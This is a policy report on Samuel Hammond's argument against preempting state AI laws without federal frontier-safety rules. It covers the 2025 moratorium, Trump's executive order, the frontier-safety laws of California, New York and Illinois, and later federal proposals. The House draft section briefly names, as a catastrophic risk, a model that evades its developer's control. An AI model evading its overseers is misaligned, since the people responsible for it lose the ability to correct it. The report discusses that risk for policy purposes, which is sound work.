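# Samuel Hammond's case against federal preemption of state AI laws without a federal standard

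## Who is Samuel Hammond, and which proposals to block state AI laws was he answering?

In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress, and then President Donald Trump, tried to stop American states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence. Samuel Hammond, an economist at a right-of-centre think tank in Washington, opposed blocking those laws unless Congress enacted safety rules for the most capable AI models in exchange. None of the proposals that Congress voted on or Trump signed that year contained such rules.

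Hammond is chief economist and director of AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a group of technologists and policy experts. His FAI staff profile, *Samuel Hammond*, lists earlier posts as director of social policy at the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, as an economist for the Government of Canada, and as a graduate research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. He studies how new technologies affect institutions, which he called their "second order effects" in his *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond* (2023) to a House subcommittee. He does not favor regulation in general. In his *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond* (2025) to the House Science Committee that February, he blamed overregulation for stunting nuclear energy and supersonic flight, though he urged export controls on advanced AI chips. He also proposed that the US AI Safety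 Institute, the government's model-testing office (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), run voluntary audits of AI models for security and reliability. FAI has also published the other side of the preemption argument. In *Be It Enacted* (2025), which appeared on its site that October, the writer Dean Ball took up Trump's call for a federal framework to override state AI rules.

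### Preemption and the moratorium

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject, under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by naming in a statute the kinds of state law it overrides. Preemption can also be implied, when a state law conflicts with a federal one or when Congress intends to be the only regulator of a whole field.

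Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, looked at how Congress had handled earlier technologies, from nuclear power to genetically modified food, and found that when it preempts state law, it usually puts a federal rule in its place. One of their cases is nutrition labelling. In the late 1980s numerous states were considering labelling bills, and food manufacturers who feared having to meet differing requirements lobbied for a single national rule. Congress wrote tough federal labelling rules, let the states enforce them and barred the states from changing them.

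The moratorium that Congress debated in 2025 would have banned states from enforcing AI-specific laws for a set period without putting federal rules in their place. Commentators disagreed about whether this counted as preemption. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide sympathetic to the idea, classed it as express preemption, which was correct as a matter of legal form. AI Frontiers called it a prohibition instead, because traditional preemption replaces what it removes. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the liberal Center for American Progress, made the same distinction, explaining that a moratorium pauses state authority and requires no federal standard.

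Frazier and Thierer answered the charge that this meant preemption without protection by arguing that existing law on consumer fraud, civil rights and defective products would still have covered AI. They also argued that Congress had overridden state rules before without creating a new regulatory regime, in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and in the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from taxing internet access.

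The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* acknowledges that Congress has preempted state laws to deregulate before. It cites the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which reduced federal control of air fares and routes and barred states from regulating them instead. But the act preempted only state laws on "rates, routes, or services", so states kept their laws on airlines' liability for damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilot licensing. The AI moratorium would have covered nearly every state law aimed at AI, and the institute found no precedent for preemption that broad without an extensive federal scheme.

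The moratorium's constitutionality was also in doubt. Fu and Phillips-Robins read the Supreme Court as holding that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors in that field. If so, a moratorium without such a scheme would have been open to challenge. But Riggs argues in *Moratoria After Murphy* that Congress may invalidate new AI regulation by moratorium without violating the anticommandeering doctrine, which bars Congress from giving orders to state legislatures. No court settled the question because the moratorium never became law.

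### The exception for "generally applicable" laws

The moratorium exempted some state laws that affect AI companies. According to Frazier and Thierer's account of the House text, states could still enforce laws that helped companies deploy AI. They could also impose requirements on design, performance, data or liability if the same requirements applied to non-AI systems doing comparable work. The moratorium would allow a general ban on deceptive trade practices but would probably block a rule requiring only companies that use AI to carry out impact assessments. Supporters relied heavily on this exception to argue that states would lose only the power to single out AI.

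Legislators and lawyers usually describe such laws as "generally applicable", and the Institute for Law & AI reports very little agreement among experts on what the phrase covers. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for example, forbids anyone to reproduce an artist's voice without permission by any technological means, so its wording does not target AI. But Tennessee passed it in 2024 because AI had become good at cloning voices. A court might therefore spare the law because of its wording or strike it down because of its purpose. The institute also raises laws that predate modern AI but happen to burden it more than other technologies, and it expects courts to reach different conclusions.

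Laws that place safety duties on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, are a much clearer case because they single out AI by design. The institute thinks a court would probably not treat California's law as generally applicable. The exception would therefore have done little to protect the state laws closest to Hammond's concern.

### From the House budget bill to the 99–1 vote

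The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the ten-year ban on 14 May 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, and the full House passed the bill on 22 May. The act was a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority, while most other legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. However, the Senate's Byrd rule bars reconciliation bills from including provisions that have no budgetary effect or only an incidental one.

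The House had attached its ban to $500 million for modernising government systems with AI. Americans for Tax Reform, which backed the moratorium, thought this link was unlikely to survive the Byrd rule. In June, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the provision so that states would have to comply with the moratorium to get money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme. Americans for Tax Reform reported that, under the Senate parliamentarian's guidance, this version could pass with a simple majority.

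It remained unclear how much money a state would have risked by defying the broadband condition. Alvarez argues that Cruz's revised text still amounted to a blanket ban and probably applied to the whole $42.5 billion programme, not just the $500 million the bill was adding to it. She also points out that the Senate version dropped a House exemption for criminal laws, which could have endangered statutes such as Utah's on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. On 25 June the Federation of American Scientists (2025) urged Congress to oppose the condition, warning that it would damage public trust.

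Cruz then agreed to a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that cut the ban to five years. Blackburn soon turned against it. Like Hammond, she wanted federal rules in place before state laws were blocked, though she wanted different rules. Until Congress passed the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework, she said, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to strike the provision, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.

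The lopsided vote may overstate senators' opposition to a ban on state AI laws. Alvarez, who was glad the moratorium failed, attributes its defeat to how it had been altered to fit the reconciliation rules, rather than to near-unanimous objection to such a ban. Cruz promised to bring the idea back.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Industry continued to ask Congress to block state AI laws. On 17 September 2025, Kinsey Fabrizio, president of the Consumer Technology Association, told a House subcommittee that state legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills that year. She called for a ten-year pause on enforcing state and local AI laws while Congress wrote a preemptive framework. Hammond testified at the same hearing. In the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), he discusses monitoring frontier models, research into controlling them,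 and chip exports, but not state laws.

In November House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as must-pass. Trump called publicly for one federal standard in place of a "patchwork", the critics' word for differing state laws that a company must follow all at once. Passage would be harder this time because, outside reconciliation, the measure needed 60 Senate votes. The Institute for Law & AI calculated that Republicans would have to win over seven Democrats, and concluded that any new moratorium would have a realistic chance only if it was packaged with some substantive federal AI policy. Republicans had published no text when the institute wrote. By 4 December Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025), an argument in favour of preemption, rated passage increasingly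 unlikely.

The White House had meanwhile prepared an executive order as another way to block state AI laws. A draft leaked on 20 November. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the administration apparently paused the order while Congress tried and again failed to pass a moratorium. Trump signed it on 11 December.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and it cannot by itself void a state law. That takes a federal statute, a regulation that an agency issues with authority from Congress, or a court ruling that the state law violates the Constitution. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) described Trump's order as one to "override state AI laws", but the means it reported were lawsuits and conditions on grants. In the order, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), Trump acknowledges that his administration "must act with the Congress" to get a national standard.

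Trump could still put pressure on the states, and *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) goes through his order section by section. The attorney general must set up a task force to sue states, arguing for instance that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had already sketched that argument in a post that Goodwin (2025), another law firm, reproduces. He wrote that a company may develop a model in one state, train it in a second, run it in a third and deliver it over national networks. A state law stands until a judge accepts the task force's case. The task force can also claim that existing federal rules preempt a state law, but that claim has little support because, as Goodwin observes, Congress hasn't acted to regulate or deregulate AI.

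Trump told the commerce secretary to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD funds, and told agencies to see which of their discretionary grants could carry a similar condition. This revived by executive action the funding condition that the Senate had struck out in July. A state can keep its law and forgo the money, or challenge the condition in court. Simon, Levi and colleagues (2025) warned clients in *White House Launches National Framework Seeking To Preempt State AI Regulation* that the order's directives raise complex constitutional issues.

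The order came closest to a federal replacement in its request to the Federal Communications Commission, whose chair must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Trump also asked his advisers to draft legislation for Congress. They cannot propose preempting state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or states' own purchasing of AI. According to Arroyo's summary of the order, however, those exemptions limit only the legislative proposal, not the lawsuits or the funding conditions.

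### The state laws at stake

Three states have enacted laws on frontier models: California, New York and Illinois. None of these laws had been enacted when the Senate voted in July 2025. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025), written nine days after the vote, still discussed frontier-model bills. California enacted SB 53 that autumn, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026.

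AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all of them share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the main duties and dates, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement, the first of its kind in any state.

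| Law | Main duties for large frontier developers | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Covers developers with over $500 million in annual revenue; fines reach $1 million for a first violation | 1 January 2027; registration already open |
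| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

In December 2026, only California's law binds developers. The other two are weeks from taking effect, and Congress has not overridden any of them. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have preempted state laws for three years, this time alongside a federal framework (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), published in mid-November by the libertarian Cato Institute, still treated federal AI legislation as a task for the incoming Congress that would have to survive a presidential veto.

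## What did Hammond argue, and why did he want federal rules first?

The condition attributed to Hammond has not been found in any dated statement of his own, so its exact terms are unknown. It is also unknown which rules he would have accepted and whether he changed his mind during 2025.

The closest evidence of Hammond's argument is a podcast interview from 22 May 2025, the day the House passed the ten-year moratorium. He was the guest on POLITICO Tech's *The ‘big, beautiful bill’ to ban state AI laws* (2025). According to the episode's summary, even some opponents of tech regulation thought the ban was too broad and too long. That description would fit Hammond, but the producers did not name him as one of them.

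Hammond's reasons have to be inferred from what he said about AI itself, mostly in his testimony to a House subcommittee on 17 September 2025. He took no position on preemption at that hearing, although the other two witnesses disagreed about it. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction that fits his views, and he may never have made it in this form.

### What Hammond told Congress about AI

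Hammond leans towards 2029 as the date for human-level AI. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that date in 1999, and Hammond thinks current trends support the prediction. According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, Hammond called 2026 "pretty aggressive" as a date for the "singularity", the point at which AI systems can build their own successors, and said only that he expected something like it this decade. A congressman then wrongly credited him with forecasting it for 2026. Hammond doesn't expect a single dramatic threshold, and he thinks robots will take many more years to match people at every physical task.

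When the subcommittee's chairwoman, Nancy Mace, asked for his biggest concern about reaching that point, he answered "that we lose control in some manner". He meant both that people might lose control of the AI systems themselves and that powerful capabilities might spread faster than institutions can adapt. He explained that the first model of a new generation costs billions of dollars to train, but the cost then falls by orders of magnitude, so many more people can obtain the same abilities. One of his examples was a high school student hacking the school's IT system when its administrator is the gym teacher.

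He also forecast that AI agents would manage a full eight-hour workday's task in eight to 14 months, or between May and November 2026, which can now be checked. He based this on a finding by METR, a research organisation that measures AI autonomy, that the length of task agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, and a model's score is the length at which it succeeds about half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored two hours and 17 minutes, and two more doublings would bring that to just over nine hours.

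By December 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The forecast held, though this measure is less precise than METR's and doesn't show in which month AI passed the eight-hour mark. It is also weak evidence about 2029, because software is one of the areas where Hammond expected AI to advance fastest.

Hammond first recommended that the government monitor frontier capabilities in real time, which he called a national security imperative. If officials learned what was coming before the public did, they would have time to prepare. He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports, faster research into controlling AI systems, stronger cybersecurity, and a review of whether existing laws are compatible with powerful AI. He noted that several of these were already priorities in Trump's AI Action Plan. Finally, he asked Congress to be open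 to new forms of government, but warned that AI also lends itself to surveillance and censorship.

Hammond fears an overbearing state as well as a helpless one. *The Narrow Path*, the Center for Humane Technology's interview with him, describes the problem as how to avoid both centralised control and uncontrollable chaos. The centre says he comes to AI from an "innovation-first standpoint". The centre itself favours a path that matches power with responsibility at every step.

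When Representative Eli Crane asked which AI regulations would be responsible, Hammond named three priorities: monitoring frontier AI, funding research into how models work and how to control them, and protecting America's lead in chips. All three are mainly jobs for the government. He did not propose requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents, so a demand for binding frontier-safety rules goes further than his answer.

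Still, real-time monitoring could easily lead to binding rules, because officials can examine an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access, and a developer that gives access voluntarily can withdraw it.

### From these views to a condition on preemption

These views could support the condition as follows:

1. AI may reach human level around 2029, and people could lose control of it or of its spread.
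2. The federal government needs early sight of frontier capabilities so that it can prepare.
3. A moratorium would stop states from regulating frontier developers without putting any federal rule in place.
4. Congress is more likely to write frontier-safety rules if AI companies want something in return, namely relief from state laws.
5. Congress should therefore grant that relief only together with frontier-safety rules.

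Hammond made the first two points to the subcommittee. The third is an interpretation of the moratorium's text, and he is not known to have made the fourth, about bargaining.

### Would a moratorium have left frontier developers without rules?

The ban would have left general laws on fraud and defective products in place. No state yet had a frontier-safety law, though, and the ban would have kept states from enforcing one. Congress has still not passed one, so if the House version of the ban had become law in July 2025, developers would have gone the 17 months since then without an enforceable state or federal frontier-safety law.

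The Senate version would have let states avoid the moratorium by declining new federal money. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, written just before the vote, reports that under the latest text a state would put its broadband funding at risk only if it took some of the new $500 million. Rich states could more easily refuse, since New York's expected share of the whole broadband programme was 0.3 percent of its state budget, compared with 22 percent for Montana. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act that June, so one of the states most likely to regulate frontier models was also among those best placed to turn the money down. The claim that a moratorium would leave no frontier rules therefore applies much more strongly to the House's flat ban than to the Senate's funding condition.

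### Do state laws give Congress a reason to bargain?

Supporters of a moratorium reasoned the other way. Kinsey Fabrizio, the industry witness at the September hearing, saw a pause as time for Congress to write a national framework. In her view, blocking state laws first would make federal rules more likely, whereas the bargaining argument implies it would make them less likely because companies would already have what they wanted.

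Some of the evidence supports the bargaining argument. After the Senate rejected the moratorium, its supporters tried to assure sceptics that a new attempt would include federal safeguards on AI safety and child protection, according to the notes to *Trump Calls for Federal AI Standard w/ Dean Ball*, a podcast episode with Hammond's FAI colleague. They had not offered this while they thought they could pass the moratorium without it.

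Before the vote, support for federal rules had not ensured that the moratorium would include them. In February 2025 Representative Jay Obernolte, who had co-chaired a bipartisan House task force on AI, told a conference that "we can't preempt something with nothing". According to Obsolete, he later became a key supporter of a moratorium that would preempt state laws without a federal standard. Fabrizio's testimony also suggests that a promised framework might contain little. She wanted it to be risk-based and to remove liability for companies that comply, but when Representative Eric Burlison asked which specific rules she would like, she offered to get back to him.

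However, state laws don't reliably push Congress into acting. When California passed a data privacy law in 2018, industry opponents also warned of a patchwork of state laws. Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind several AI safety bills, pointed out in 2024 that Congress still hadn't passed a national privacy law six years later. He blamed companies that ask for federal rules and then lobby against them. At the 2025 hearing, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution and Fabrizio disagreed about the moratorium, but both still asked for a federal privacy law.

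The bargain can work, as it did in food labelling, where state bills led manufacturers to seek a national rule, but in privacy it has stalled for years. The argument for keeping state laws as leverage is therefore stronger as a reason not to give them up without a federal standard in return than as a prediction that Congress will pass one.

In *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes a simpler case for waiting, one that doesn't depend on state laws forcing anyone to negotiate. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing existing laws, so Congress clearly believed it could override state laws after they passed. It could wait until a state law caused real trouble, or until it had a federal bill ready on the same subject. But companies would have to pay to comply with state laws in the meantime.

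### Was ten years too long?

The moratorium can be compared with Hammond's timeline, though this example is not his own. The House ban would have run for ten years from enactment. If enacted in July 2025, it would have ended in July 2035, about six years after 2029, his date for human-level AI. Even the five-year version that Senators Cruz and Blackburn briefly agreed on would have lasted until July 2030. If Hammond is right about 2029, states would have been unable to regulate frontier developers in the years when he expects the danger to grow most.

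But Congress could have replaced the ten-year ban on state AI regulation with a federal standard as soon as it had the votes, so the length of the ban matters mainly if Congress is slow.

In *Ninety-five theses on AI*, a list from his newsletter Second Best that another blog reposted in March 2025, Hammond wrote that Congress would need a "degree of legislative productivity not seen since FDR". He also thought that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would probably bring state collapse or regime change even in the best case, and that government agencies would need deep reforms to keep up. A legislature with that much to do could easily leave a supposedly temporary gap between preemption and a federal standard open for years.

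The same pessimism creates a problem for his condition. If Congress can't pass frontier-safety rules in time, refusing to preempt state laws leaves the states to regulate alone, even though Hammond assigned the job of monitoring the frontier for national security to the federal government. A federal standard could also go out of date. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in 2025 that AI could advance too quickly for a detailed rulemaking process that takes several years. If states could no longer fill the gaps, an outdated federal standard would have some of the same effect as a moratorium.

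### Is frontier safety different from other AI regulation?

Hammond may want national rules for frontier models but see little value in most state laws on how people use AI. That would fit his general outlook. He told the subcommittee that the government should loosen occupational licensing to help workers change jobs, and his worries about AI centre on the most capable systems and the chips behind them. But he did not draw this distinction at the hearing, so this is an inference about his view of preemption.

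There is a good case for treating frontier safety as a federal matter. In their history of preemption for the Carnegie Endowment, Fu and Phillips-Robins identify three main reasons Congress has overridden state laws on new technologies: to keep conflicting laws from fragmenting a national industry, to stop a few states from setting rules for everyone else, and to draw on federal expertise, especially on national security. The third applies directly to frontier models if, as Hammond argues, their capabilities are a national security concern. It applies much less to the work Turner Lee defended at the hearing, such as state attorneys general trying to protect grandmothers from AI scams.

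The moratorium's opponents had concerns that make such a trade difficult. Mowshowitz observed that the most important of them talked about big technology companies, children's safety, privacy, copyright and bias against conservatives, but hardly mentioned catastrophic risk. A bill that offered frontier-safety rules in exchange for blocking state laws on the other subjects might have met Hammond's condition and still failed to win over most of the people who had defeated the moratorium.

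## Which federal rules would be enough to justify overriding the states?

To replace state powers with federal rules, Congress would have to decide which state powers end, which federal duties begin, who enforces those duties and how long the arrangement lasts. These decisions affect one another. For example, even strict federal duties are a weaker substitute for state powers if they begin a year after those powers end.

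At least four proposals since October 2025 have offered federal AI rules in exchange for overriding state laws, and Congress has enacted none of them. Dean Ball, Hammond's colleague at the Foundation for American Innovation, published the earliest. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill developed from that draft. In October Politico published a bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

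Hammond's view of these proposals is unconfirmed, so any judgement below about whether one would satisfy him is inferred from the condition attributed to him.

| Proposal | State powers that would end | Federal duties that would begin | Who would enforce them | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | New laws aimed at AI developers on pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health | Publish frontier safety plans and model specifications | Ball's summary names no enforcer | Limits on states: three years. Federal duties: permanent |
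| Great American AI Act (draft) | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports and outside audits | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general; CAISI licenses the auditors | Three years for both |
| FRONTIER Act | Differing state rules on transparency, audits and reporting of catastrophic risk | Model cards, risk frameworks, audits and incident reports | Not given in the sponsors' announcement | Not given in the sponsors' announcement |
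| Anthropic's draft bill | Some state laws; Anthropic plans to reword this part | Outside evaluation, by evaluators who need no licence | The government could ask a court to block a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Unconfirmed |

The White House also published a legislative framework in March 2026. A White House fact sheet from June, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), appears to list some of the framework's aims: supporting creators, defending free speech, enabling innovation and building an AI-ready workforce. None of these would require developers to address catastrophic risk. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI gives another reason to doubt that the framework would have met Hammond's condition. Bullock recalls in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that administration officials spent months dismissing national security concerns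 about AI and trying to preempt state safety laws. Their position shifted only after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

### Ball's proposal: publish the safety plan

Ball would require two kinds of disclosure. Companies that spend enough on AI research and development would publish how they test frontier models and limit the risks. Companies whose language models have enough monthly users would publish a "model specification" describing how they intend the model to behave, with an annex on any changes they make for children. In return, for three years states could not enact laws aimed at AI developers on the four subjects in the table. After that, states would regain those powers, but the companies would still have to disclose.

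Hammond chose a spending threshold because a revenue threshold would miss frontier developers that sell nothing. His example is Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily on research and plans no product until it reaches superintelligence.

Ball accepts that frontier models can already give meaningful help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology. But he thinks government rules on how to reduce those risks would probably cause more problems than they solve, so he would let each company decide what its safety plan contains. California's SB 53 already shows the weakness of this approach. Bullock reports that Elon Musk's xAI complies with the law by publishing a framework that describes its practices in cursory terms.

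Ball's summary includes no outside audits or incident reports, so his proposal would meet Hammond's condition only if publishing a plan counts as a substantive safety rule. A published plan would give officials only a small part of the real-time monitoring that Hammond wanted.

### The House draft: duties, audits and fines

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion), counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning.

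A developer that makes such a model and has more than $50 million in annual revenue would have to publish a report on each new model no later than its release. It would also have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days. Such incidents include theft of the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work), failure of its safeguards and loss of control. If an incident put lives at imminent risk, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

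Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent verification organisation, a licensed outside body that checks their work. The checks would run as follows:

1. CAISI licenses an organisation after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate.
2. The developer gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
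3. At least twice a year, the organisation assesses whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough.
4. It reports to CAISI, which can order extra audits.
5. If a developer's violation poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the organisation must refer it to the attorney general within seven days.

The draft calls risk mitigation acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer that expected enormous benefits could defend a higher level of danger. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

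The US attorney general could seek fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general who opted in could sue too, though a federal case would take priority over theirs. States would lose the power to write rules on model development but could help enforce federal rules, as they do with food labels.

The timing is less favourable to the states. If the draft became law on 1 January 2027, states would lose their powers that day, but large developers would have until 1 January 2028 to publish frameworks and hire auditors. Reports on new models would begin immediately, and incident reports would begin once CAISI had set up a channel for them, within 180 days. Unless Congress renewed them, the preemption, the safety duties and CAISI's statutory mandate would all expire on 1 January 2030. The states would therefore give up their powers for three years in exchange for about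 two years of federal frameworks and audits.

### Would the House draft meet Hammond's condition?

The draft would probably be enough for Hammond, because it places binding duties on frontier developers that address loss of control, his biggest concern. Those duties would also give the government part of the early warning he asked for. CAISI would track progress at the frontier, and the auditors would report to it on models the public might not yet have seen. Bullock says the draft also authorises $100 million a year for CAISI.

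He also explains why federal audits could work better than state audits. Under the Illinois law, developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors who want business have a reason to be lenient. The law requires auditors only to follow generally accepted standards. CAISI could write detailed rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the licence of an auditor who approved unsafe models. The licence would matter a great deal because the draft would also protect licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits.

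Bullock points out that the draft penalises a developer for failing to hire an auditor or grant access, but might not require it to act on the auditor's recommendations. A developer could be fined for breaking its own framework, but perhaps not for having a poor one. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards by regulation, but Bullock is not confident that it would, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical about AI safety.

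Bullock considers the draft the best publicly proposed federal framework for frontier safety, but he concludes that enacting it as written would do more harm than good because of the state laws it would remove.

### How a safety bill could remove a child-protection law

Texas prohibits developing an AI system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. It also prohibits developing one that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct. Bullock thinks the House draft would almost certainly preempt both bans, because they regulate how companies develop AI.

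The draft would not replace them with anything comparable. Its federal duties concern mass casualties and billion-dollar losses, and Bullock finds no child-safety provisions in it. Texas could still enforce general criminal laws against people who make or share such images, because the draft does not preempt laws of general applicability, but the state would lose a rule aimed specifically at those who build the tools.

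A bill can therefore satisfy a condition about frontier safety and still remove unrelated protections. To avoid this, Bullock (2025) proposed in an earlier article, *AI Federalism*, that Congress should override state laws only on the subjects its own rules cover. For example, federal whistleblower protections for AI workers would replace state ones, and federal transparency rules would replace state ones. A more extensive federal scheme could justify wider preemption, but he notes that even federal control of nuclear safety left many state laws on power plants in force.

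Some commentators believe the House draft already works this way and would displace only the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock says that if this were clearly true, most people in AI safety would support the draft or at least stop opposing it. He doubts a court would read it so narrowly. Besides the Texas bans, he expects the draft to displace California's AB 2013, which makes developers disclose information about their training data, and a Colorado law on automated decisions.

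He worries even more about laws states have not yet written. As AI becomes more capable, states may want to pass measures between 2027 and 2029 that would have been politically impossible in 2026. Congress passes AI laws much less easily than states do, so a federal framework that was adequate in 2026 could stay in place after it had become too weak. Hammond's condition, at least as attributed to him, does not cover updating the federal rules.

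### Can Congress separate development from deployment?

To limit the harm from overriding state laws, the House draft would bar states from regulating how a company trains and tests a model, but let them regulate how anyone offers or uses it after release. This division is appealing because a company usually trains one model for the whole country, while people use it in schools, clinics and workplaces that states already regulate.

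Ball makes a similar distinction, but his depends on whom the law regulates. Within his four subjects, a state could tell therapists how to use AI or keep it out of certain schools, but it could not require developers to change their systems "simply to serve customers in the state". He wants to prevent one state's demands from altering a product that everyone else uses.

A rule about a released product can force a company to change how it builds that product. Suppose a state allowed companies to offer a chatbot only if it refused to produce sexual images of minors. On its face, the law would regulate deployment, and the House draft expressly protects such laws. But if developers could comply only by retraining the model, they could argue that the state was really regulating development.

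Bullock thinks courts might accept that argument. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain pig meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouse operations, which federal law barred states from doing. If courts read the AI draft in the same way, state laws on chatbots and children could be preempted. Bullock gives the example of Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, which regulates chatbot operators, who may be able to comply only through model training.

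DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) is more reassuring. It predicts that state laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots will survive. The draft's wording supports that prediction, since it protects any state law on "activities occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model. Bullock says only that the draft might preempt the chatbot laws. The Texas bans are much more vulnerable to preemption because they forbid development outright.

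Ball's proposal would probably leave the Texas bans in place, since sexual images of children are not among the four subjects it covers. Its federal safety rules are weaker than the House draft's, but it would preempt less state law on this point. Bullock praises Ball for naming specific categories, but thinks the proposal's definition of "mental health" is too broad and would block many harmless or useful state laws. Bullock also suggests that two years of preemption might be better than three, given how fast AI changes.

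### From the House draft to the FRONTIER Act

The House draft met opposition within hours. A group of House Democrats said in the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock replied that Congress had no stronger framework to consider.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Representative Jay Obernolte's office says it would create a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). If its preemption covers only those subjects, it would resemble the matched exchange that Bullock recommended, and the Texas bans would probably survive. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, says it ties coverage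 to spending on AI research and development. That could cover companies like Safe Superintelligence, which the June draft would have missed if they had no revenue.

This makes the FRONTIER Act the most promising candidate for meeting Hammond's condition without removing much else, provided its text matches the sponsors' description. Advocates of stricter rules were only partly satisfied. ARI titled its assessment *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to committee the day it was introduced and has had no action since. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

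Anthropic's bill looks less likely to satisfy Hammond. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that safety advocates thought the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Without licensing, CAISI could not reject an evaluator for being too close to the industry, which would bring back the problem Bullock sees in Illinois. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, so how far the bill would override the states is still unsettled.

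### Could the White House accord count as a federal standard?

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

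These commitments resemble parts of the House draft, but they are voluntary. They were presented as "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026), but the attorney general cannot enforce a moral obligation in court. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, speaking at the launch, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

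The accord is not legally binding, so it is not a federal standard and cannot override state law. Congress could turn the commitments into a statute, and the companies' experience with auditors might help it write one. But if Congress cited the accord as a reason to block state laws, states would lose enforceable rules in exchange for promises that companies could withdraw.

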